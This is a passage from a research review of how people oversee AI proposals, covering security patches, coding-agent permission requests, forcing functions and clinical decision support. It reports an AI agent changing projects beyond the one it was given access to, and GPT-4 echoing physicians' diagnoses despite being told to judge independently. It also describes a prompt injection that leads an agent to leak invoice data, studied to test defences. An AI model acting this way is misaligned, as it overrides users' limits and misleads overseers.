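Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written patches for each of four security flaws. Participants favoured patches that had a clear explanation of how they fixed the flaw, kept the program working as before and looked easy to install. A clear explanation seems to make people more likely to approve a patch. But the researchers didn't show the same patch with and without an explanation,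 so it is unknown whether an explanation makes people more likely to approve a bad one.

After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch because their suspicion of AI outweighed their own judgment of the code.

Suspicion doesn't necessarily lead to better checking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which researchers labelled some human-written code as the work of an invented AI tool. According to a summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), developers looked at the labelled code for longer but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

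An explanation can still give a developer something to check, even if it doesn't make the AI more accurate. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. The main benefit was that a developer could run the proposed fix against tests. But a patch can pass a test and still be wrong, as the AutoSD experiment shows. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) gave developers four such patches and one correct one for each bug. It suggests showing how each patch changes the values inside the running program, since an explanation of the bug leaves out the effects of the fix.

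### Missing errors in work that looks finished

Programmers often miss errors in an agent's work even when they check it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the tests on screen, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but was still wrong. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

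Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other means |

The biggest losses came from checking the wrong things. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. To discover this, a participant had to try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but still didn't recognise it, much like the life-support students who looked at a reading without taking it in.

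Like the electrocardiogram in the heartbeat case, the passing tests were real evidence but couldn't reveal the error. They may also have made participants too confident. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

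Seeing their own mistakes may have helped too. After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

Visible failures seemed to affect participants only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. In the life-support simulation, students who had seen the aid fail kept checking thoroughly through 20 correct diagnoses. But the 11 cases came from six people, so the difference between the studies may not be meaningful.

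Participants in this study were approving new features, so they had no diagnosis to consider. No one did the tasks without the agent, so we don't know how many of the same errors people would have made themselves.

A reasonable-looking process can also make a wrong result more believable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed a child's ticket price. Only half of the participants whose agent guessed the price noticed that it had.

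The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible. This is similar to carry-over, because they trusted a part of the work they hadn't checked on the basis of another part that was sound.

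For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's detailed record. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so this small gain of two correct judgments came from accepting more right answers. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed, since the agent sometimes wrongly judged a requirement to be complete. The study gives no sign that better-organised evidence made people more likely to reject wrong answers, but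 with 12 participants it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### What makes people look harder at a request

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of permission. They were also more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment, where mistakes can do less damage.

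These habits should offer some protection against a dangerous fix, but they may fail when the fix follows naturally from a correct diagnosis. About 67% of respondents said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. Once an engineer accepts that the service has run out of database connections, restarting the database fits the task. The diagnosis could remove one of the warning signs people rely on, even if it doesn't establish whether a restart is safe. The study didn't test this, and people may not know what influences their decisions.

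Repetition and time pressure also reduce scrutiny. About a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Researchers call the decline in attention after many requests *approval fatigue*. Respondents also reported skimping on the agent's reasoning, with 42% sometimes doing so because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing, testing the result afterwards and shipping it if it worked.

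Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93% for how often users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve its requests. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how many requests deserved approval. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, people who approve 93 might be refusing all five harmful ones and two harmless ones, or refusing seven harmless ones and approving every harmful one. At Meta, engineers accepted 90% of the updates to Diviner's instructions that reached them for final approval, but those updates had already passed automated checks, so most of them may have deserved approval.

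An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also describe, gives more direct evidence that people approve bad actions. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and they had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's proper role. Letting people write rules in advance blocked fewer of these actions than asking them about each one or having an AI model review them. Participants mostly wrote rules that told the agent to ask them, so they still had to make the decisions later.

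An agent may also do something other than what a person thought they had approved, as happened to one interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Relying on the plan adds a further risk when approving a fix, because the agent may carry out a safe plan with unsafe commands.

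## Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer

If reviewers approve an AI's proposal too easily because it is already on the screen, designers can hold it back until the reviewers have thought about the case. A step that interrupts a quick judgment is called a *cognitive forcing function*. Medicine has older examples, such as checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis. AI systems usually do this in one of three ways: the person answers before seeing the AI's answer, the system waits before showing it, or the person has to ask for it.

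Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer can only protect the judgments they make at that point. A doctor who only has to name the heart rhythm before seeing the AI's diagnosis may never think about whether diltiazem is safe.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three forms on a task with two linked choices. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The first choice resembles a diagnosis and the second a remedy.

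A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals, and it always suggested replacements for the ingredient it named. Some participants saw its suggestions at once. Three other groups either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestions, or clicked a button to see them. The table combines these three groups because the researchers found no significant differences among them.

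| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI shown after a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals: right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong: right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient and its replacement | | 30% | 26% |

The forcing steps clearly helped people reject the wrong ingredient, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost because of the AI's errors. Their effect on the two choices together was small and not significant. Judging from the averages, about 47% of people who accepted the wrong ingredient also took the AI's replacement when they saw everything at once, compared with about 54% after a forcing step. The steps therefore showed no sign of making people more critical of the remedy once they had accepted the diagnosis.

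That still doesn't test the heartbeat case, because the AI's mistakes were all about the ingredient. Nobody saw the right ingredient paired with a bad replacement.

In a hospital, the three forms would probably protect different judgments. Answering first could protect both the diagnosis and the action, but only if the doctor has to commit to both. A delay protects whatever the doctor thinks about while waiting, which may well be the heart rhythm rather than the drug. Showing the AI's answer only on request keeps it from influencing a doctor who never asks, but a doctor who is already sure that diltiazem is fine will order it without asking.

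The same problem affects a proposal to show AI help only when clinicians are unsure. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* attributes this idea to Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team found that AI assistance didn't improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists because they gave it too little weight. Hiding the AI from confident clinicians would spare them some bad advice, but it would also remove a possible warning when they are wrong.

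### What the forcing steps cost

In the meal experiment, the forcing steps seem to have made people reject more good advice. They raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%.

With effects of that size, a forcing step raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, each mistake avoided would have to matter about five times as much as each right answer lost for the step to be worthwhile. That could easily be true of a dangerous drug but is unlikely for most routine proposals. These thresholds are rough because the five-point fall is an estimate from rounded averages.

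Participants also found the systems with forcing steps more complex. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design prevents errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that the steps mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in choosing the ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among participants who enjoyed effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. But the share of answers with both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and only from 3% to 6% in the second, where the increase was not statistically significant. People who enjoy effortful thinking less may stop after checking the diagnosis.

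### Who goes first in reading X-rays

Professionals who answer first may hardly use the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The AI flagged a finding only if its confidence was at least 60%, so comparing findings just above and just below that threshold helps estimate the effect of the flags themselves. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 15 points for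 those who answered first, who gave nearly all of their answers before seeing a flag. The flags therefore seem to have added about 13 points for borderline findings.

This influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings where experts rarely disagree, radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start were correct 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Those who answered first were correct 94% and 66% of the time, respectively. Overall accuracy was almost the same for the two groups, at 91% and 90%.

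The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Judging from the published accuracy figures, the AI was probably right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Answering first reduced the radiologists' anchoring on the AI, but they seem to have anchored on their own initial answers instead.

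Answering first didn't take noticeably longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. Radiologists who answered first called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people this difference could be chance.

For findings that needed urgent care, the order made little difference. Radiologists accepted 67% of the AI's flags when they saw them from the start and 65% when they answered first. They may already have been careful where mistakes were dangerous. If doctors are similarly careful with risky drugs, asking them to judge first would help less than the averages suggest. But the radiologists chose no treatments and the AI gave no written reasons, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to a persuasive language model.

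### Diagnosis and next steps with a language model

The more recent *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found a small advantage for seeing the AI's answer first. The researchers gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's suggested diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison with their own, and decided whether to revise their answers.

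Physicians' final answers averaged 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that was not significant. The second group's initial, unaided answers averaged 75%. No group reconsidered the case without AI, so some of the improvement from 75% to 82% might have come from reconsidering alone.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and the next steps. This may not count against asking people to commit to an action early, because the score combined the two judgments and the gain might have come from the diagnosis alone. The next steps were also ways to evaluate the case further, not treatments. The researchers didn't plant any errors in the advice, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so a workflow that made physicians rely on it more would tend to raise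 their scores.

Physicians who answered first were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After the physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A written argument may give people more reason to reconsider than a flag does, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

The trial also revealed a problem with showing the model a person's answer too early. The researchers told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's views, but it didn't always do so. In 29 sampled cases where it had received the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where it went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician's unaided answer 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

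When the AI repeats a doctor's answer like this, it can look like independent confirmation. If a doctor writes "diltiazem" and the AI then recommends diltiazem, the agreement is weak evidence that the drug is right if the AI copied the answer, or if the two reached it separately but neither had seen the ultrasound report. Yet about 96% of the physicians in each group said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

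No trial from 2026 seems to have compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer for treatment decisions where the diagnosis was right but the treatment was wrong. In the skin diagnosis study described earlier, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a view, but the study covered only diagnosis.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested the opposite of asking doctors to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI displayed possible diagnoses throughout the conversation. This raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of possible diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%, and made consultations 10.7% longer.

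When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of diagnoses matched it among doctors who could see it and 38.8% among doctors who couldn't, a difference that was not significant. If these figures are about right, asking for the doctor's answer first could prevent at most 17 of every 56 such errors, because in the other 39 the doctor would have given the same wrong answer without seeing the AI's. Asking first also wouldn't help a doctor who would write down diltiazem out of habit.

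### Letting the machine comment on the person's plan

A *critiquing system* deals with that limit by examining the person's own answer. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) explains that an ordinary expert system takes in a problem and produces a solution, while a critiquing system takes in both the problem and the user's solution and comments on that solution. The user's solution can be a course of action as well as a diagnosis. In *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993), the comments include possible risks, alternatives and improvements.

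A system can produce the comments in two main ways. It can work out its own solution and point out the differences, or it can check the user's solution against known rules. Checking against rules requires much less knowledge. For example, a program could warn against diltiazem for a patient with a low ejection fraction even if it couldn't read a heart trace or choose a better drug.

The best-known experiments come from blood banks. Before a transfusion, technologists look for antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donor's red cells. They use a table of test reactions to rule out antibodies one at a time, so a program can check each step and flag errors. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who had such a program with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, those with the program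 made significantly fewer wrong identifications (p < 0.000005).

This is strong evidence that timely comments can reduce errors in a well-defined task. It doesn't show that comments work better than a suggested answer, because the comparison group had neither. The technologists were also making a diagnosis, whereas treatment decisions often have several acceptable answers, which makes it harder for a program to distinguish a mistake from a reasonable preference.

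Clinicians may also ignore good comments. The alerts in the 2026 primary care trial described in the opening section worked much like a critiquing system, and clinicians seldom followed them fully.

If the program can't open the ultrasound report, it won't flag a problem with diltiazem, and the doctor may mistake the lack of comments for approval. Clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment may have made a similar mistake when the AI withheld its predictions. A critiquing system should therefore list what it couldn't check.

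### Two steps for the heartbeat case

These ideas suggest a procedure that separates the doctor's judgment of the diagnosis from the judgment of the drug.

1. The AI shows its diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and the features of the trace that support it, but no treatment. The doctor accepts or rejects the diagnosis. If the doctor rejects it, the AI doesn't go on to propose a treatment for it.
2. The doctor writes down a treatment, or the conditions that any treatment must meet. Only then does the AI's proposal appear beside the doctor's note, for the doctor to approve, change or refuse.

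Suppose the doctor writes, "Slow the heart rate. No diltiazem if the ejection fraction is 40% or lower. Ejection fraction not known." Unlike the heart trace, the last sentence gives the doctor a reason to look for the ultrasound report. When the AI then proposes diltiazem, the doctor can see that it breaks a condition they already wrote down, and can choose digoxin or amiodarone instead.

A little evidence suggests that asking people for their own verdict makes them check the source material. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three trial sessions for a fact-checking experiment, people asked to decide whether claims were true often read the source documents and ignored the AI. To make people pay attention to the AI, the researchers changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. Three sessions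 are weak evidence, and the documents were on the same screen, whereas the doctor would have to search for the scan. Still, the observation fits the flight-planning study, in which pilots who had to draw their own routes examined the weather more closely.

The procedure would not help every doctor. Suppose 100 doctors see this patient. Thirty know the rule about ejection fraction and would open the scan without being prompted, 50 know the rule but wouldn't open the scan, and 20 don't know the rule. If only doctors who know the rule and see the scan refuse diltiazem, 70 approve it. If writing down conditions prompts half of the 50 to open the scan, 45 still approve it. A critiquing system that had this one rule and could read the scan could warn all 45. These numbers are invented, but they show why a forcing step can't replace a check of the drug itself.

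Researchers have tested some parts of the procedure and not others.

| Part of the procedure | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Forming a diagnosis before seeing the AI's | Fogliato and colleagues found less agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong |
| Accepting or rejecting the AI's diagnosis before seeing its treatment | Untested |
| Choosing a treatment before seeing the AI's | Physicians in the simulated intensive care unit did this and stopped most unsafe doses, but no group saw the AI's doses first |
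| Writing down conditions instead of a treatment | Untested |
| Receiving comments on one's own answer | Guerlain and colleagues found fewer errors in identifying antibodies |

The procedure as described protects the doctor's judgment about the action from the AI's influence more than it protects the diagnosis, because the doctor sees the AI's diagnosis before giving an opinion on it. Asking the doctor to name the rhythm first would protect both, but would add a step.

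It may also be better for doctors to write down the conditions a drug must meet than to name a drug. A doctor who has written "amiodarone" might defend it against a better suggestion, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have defended their first answers. Several drugs can meet the same conditions, so a doctor who has written only conditions has less to defend. The AI should generate its proposal before it receives the doctor's note, to avoid the echo that Everett and colleagues found. Both suggestions are plausible but untested.

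In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer when the researchers excluded those who hadn't followed the instructions. That delay is probably acceptable for a stable patient, but in an emergency no one should have to complete a form before treating the patient.

Doctors would also tire of the procedure if every minor proposal required it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and considering the AI's uncertainty when choosing those cases. For treatments, uncertainty about the diagnosis would be a poor criterion, since the AI in the heartbeat case could be rightly certain of atrial fibrillation and still propose the wrong treatment. It would make more sense to require the procedure for drugs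 with serious contraindications or hard-to-reverse effects.

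## Giving the proposed action its own evidence and its own approval

Even if doctors have to think before they see an AI's proposal, a screen that shows only "atrial fibrillation: give diltiazem" and an approval button leaves them to look elsewhere for the fact that rules out the drug. Designers could put the action's consequences, the evidence against it and the alternatives beside the button. They could also ask doctors to approve the diagnosis and the action separately. Researchers have tested several ways of showing more about the action, with mixed results, but they don't seem to have tested separate approval.

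### Showing what an action would do

An action can look harmless and still be wrong because of something recorded elsewhere. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions, copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks as ordinary as diltiazem does in the heartbeat case. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

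The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's rules. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

- A conventional prompt briefly described the action.
- A detailed prompt added specifics such as the exact file and recipient.
- A log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order.
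- A "Cumulative Consent Ledger" contained the same facts as the log, but stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left people to judge whether that broke the rule, and they could open the records behind the statement.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
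| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which presented the same facts as the log in a different arrangement. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Rearranging the facts may therefore have had no effect on unsafe approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with the ledger.

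With the ledger, people were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8) and also more reluctant to approve any request (c rose from about −0.8 to −0.2). The reluctance would matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. If one request in 100 were unsafe and these approval rates held, people using the ledger would refuse about 19 more legitimate requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. That might be worthwhile for dangerous drugs but not for routine file changes. The rates might not hold, because people who rarely see a violation may stop reading carefully.

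The ledger showed no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The statements people saw were all correct, so the experiment can't show whether they would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues consider testing this a necessary next step.

For the heartbeat case, the statement might be, "Last year's scan showed a badly weakened left ventricle. Diltiazem would weaken its contraction further." The software would have to find the scan first. It should probably also show the relevant line of the scan report, because a summary can lead people to check its source less. In the main fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people each judged whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Whether the AI was right or wrong, they named the source documents as the most useful information,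 but they used them less often when the AI also gave a written explanation.

### Evidence for and against each option

A statement of consequences still covers only the action the AI proposed. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, suggests a broader change called *evaluative AI*. The system narrows the possibilities to a few plausible ones instead of recommending one answer and defending it. The person chooses which to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against each. Miller intends this for important, infrequent decisions where there is time to explore.

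In Miller's example, which is about diagnosis, a system narrows seven possible skin diseases to three, then shows that bleeding and scarring are evidence for one kind of skin cancer, while itchiness and an asymmetric shape are evidence against it. The same layout could compare treatments in the heartbeat case.

| Drug | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diltiazem | Slows the heart within minutes and works in most patients | Unsafe with a badly weakened left ventricle, which last year's scan shows |
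| Digoxin | An option for a patient with a weakened ventricle | May take hours to work |
| Amiodarone | An option for a critically ill patient with a weakened ventricle | Stays in the body for weeks, so a mistake is hard to undo |

A doctor who reads the first row sees the decisive fact even if they would not have thought to look for it. An ordinary explanation of why the AI chose diltiazem would probably cover only the column in the drug's favour.

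Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly each fact counts:

**weight of evidence = log [P(fact | option right) / P(fact | option wrong)]**

A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight counts against it. If the facts are independent, you can add their weights. In the database case, suppose a log entry appears in 60% of incidents where a restart is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. Seeing that entry triples the odds that a restart is right, raising the probability from 0.59 to 0.81. That is above the approval threshold of 0.75, but another fact with a large negative weight could bring it back below the threshold.

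To test the approach, the researchers asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong on half of the houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The evidence about the AI's answer, but not the answer | 54.2% | 41.3% |
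| The evidence about all three prices, but not the AI's answer | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the AI's answer was not enough to help people tell when it was right. The published averages imply a d′ of about 0.3 for people who saw the answer, 0.1 for those who saw only the evidence about it, and 0.6 for those who could compare all three prices. Comparing the prices therefore seems to have helped people use the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, and it took no longer. But for one house the evidence favoured the wrong price, and Le and colleagues report that all the participants followed it.

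A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. The group that could click to see evidence for and against had the worst average score, though the differences among the five groups were not significant. The AI was not much better at the task than the participants, so they had little to gain from using it.

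Only 62.6% of the people in that group opened the evidence in every round. People could ignore a button marked "evidence against" just as they leave the ultrasound report unopened, so the most serious objection to an action should probably be visible from the start. The organised evidence may also have distracted people from the case. When they described their decisions, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 among people working without AI.

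In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether AI recommendations change how much evidence people require. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its recommendations made people more willing to answer yes, with or without explanations, and people who knew more about the task were no less affected. Showing people evidence without a recommendation caused no significant shift, but they took an average of 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation.

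Accuracy was about the same in all the groups. People working without AI were very reluctant to answer yes, so the shift toward yes, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", wasn't necessarily a mistake. The same shift would be more worrying where a wrong yes does much more harm than a wrong no, as with diltiazem.

None of these three experiments asked people to choose a remedy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports an experiment in which 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made significantly more correct decisions when an AI summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Results with a summary alone did not differ significantly from results with no AI or with both a summary and a recommendation. The experiment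 therefore doesn't show that adding recommendations is better, but it is a reason not to assume that removing them is harmless in an emergency.

### Supporting pilots before they have to choose

Pilots often plan for emergencies before anything goes wrong, so an aid can help them think about their options in advance. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In three scenarios, the pilots had to divert to another airport, using a table of nearby airports on a tablet. Eight pilots had only the table, and eight also received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. Another eight had *continuous support*, which marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The last eight had continuous support followed by recommendations.

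One scenario closely resembles the heartbeat case. A power cut closed Hamburg airport, so the pilots knew exactly what the problem was. The system favoured Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of space, and the system didn't account for traffic.

Six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations chose Hanover, compared with one of the eight who had the plain table, a statistically significant difference. This is some of the best evidence that experienced people can accept a standard but wrong action for a problem they understand. However, no AI had diagnosed the problem, so trust in a diagnosis can't explain the result.

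Four pilots with continuous support and three with both kinds of help chose Hanover. Both numbers are lower than six, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Two later papers, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) and *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), describe continuous support as leading to less overreliance than recommendations, but groups of eight pilots are too small to establish that.

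Thinking independently seems to have helped. Only two pilots in the recommendation group avoided Hanover. Both did so because of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

The marks on the table could also mislead. The system highlighted slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, a good alternative. Many pilots considered the runways safe but found the colour hard to ignore. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," one said, explaining why Hanover had seemed attractive. Hanover's real problem was traffic, but the table had no column for it. A list of evidence about a drug could also mislead if it highlighted minor side effects and left out the weakened ventricle.

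When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided an average of 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was just short of statistically significant. Many pilots had already picked an airport for such an emergency and took the recommendation as confirmation.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* later broadened the idea to *process-oriented support*, in which an AI helps with the steps leading up to a decision. Any recommendation should be easy to verify or should follow from smaller pieces of help. Other researchers have returned to recommendations with *LeRAAT* (2025), which connects a language model to a flight simulator so that it can, for example, suggest an airport that suits the aircraft's faults and the weather. The system that Zhang and colleagues tested ranked airports with a hand-tuned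 formula and gave no written arguments, so pilots might respond differently to a language model.

### Withholding a diagnosis or blocking an action

A system can also abstain when it lacks enough evidence. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which looks for the causes of network failures in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An earlier system added up weighted scores from many sensors and always identified the device with the highest total as the cause. Between 18% and 22% of its answers were false positives.

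CoreSec requires certain readings before it identifies a particular kind of device as the cause. If one of those readings is missing or out of date, CoreSec won't identify that kind of device as the cause, even if other readings point to it. If it still can't identify a cause after 16 minutes, it gives no diagnosis and suppresses automatic repairs. Engineers receive a summary of which readings were missing and which devices looked suspicious. This makes it harder to mistake the lack of a diagnosis for a sign that nothing is wrong.

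According to internal reviews, withholding diagnoses reduced wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%. CoreSec now withholds a diagnosis in 1.5% of incidents, and its false positive rate is below 1%. It has handled more than 700,000 incidents, but nobody ran a blinded evaluation. The engineers who determined each incident's cause could see CoreSec's diagnosis.

This safeguard stops actions that would follow from a doubtful diagnosis. It wouldn't stop diltiazem in the heartbeat case, where the diagnosis is certain. A designer could apply the same rule to the facts the action depends on, so the AI couldn't propose diltiazem without a recent ejection fraction. The AI would then request a scan or suggest a drug that is safe whatever the ejection fraction is.

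Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic check on actions. Their software tracks where the contents of each file came from and blocks any action that would break the user's rules or that it can't assess. In simulated attacks on two small language models, the software reduced runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. With the software running, each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

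The check depended on complete records and specific rules. When some of the records were missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the software caught 69 when it could consult the user's own rules and 30 when it couldn't. Without those rules, it also raised three times as many false alarms. This suggests that a hospital would find a rule about diltiazem and ejection fraction more useful than a general warning that a drug is risky.

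### Approving the diagnosis and the action separately

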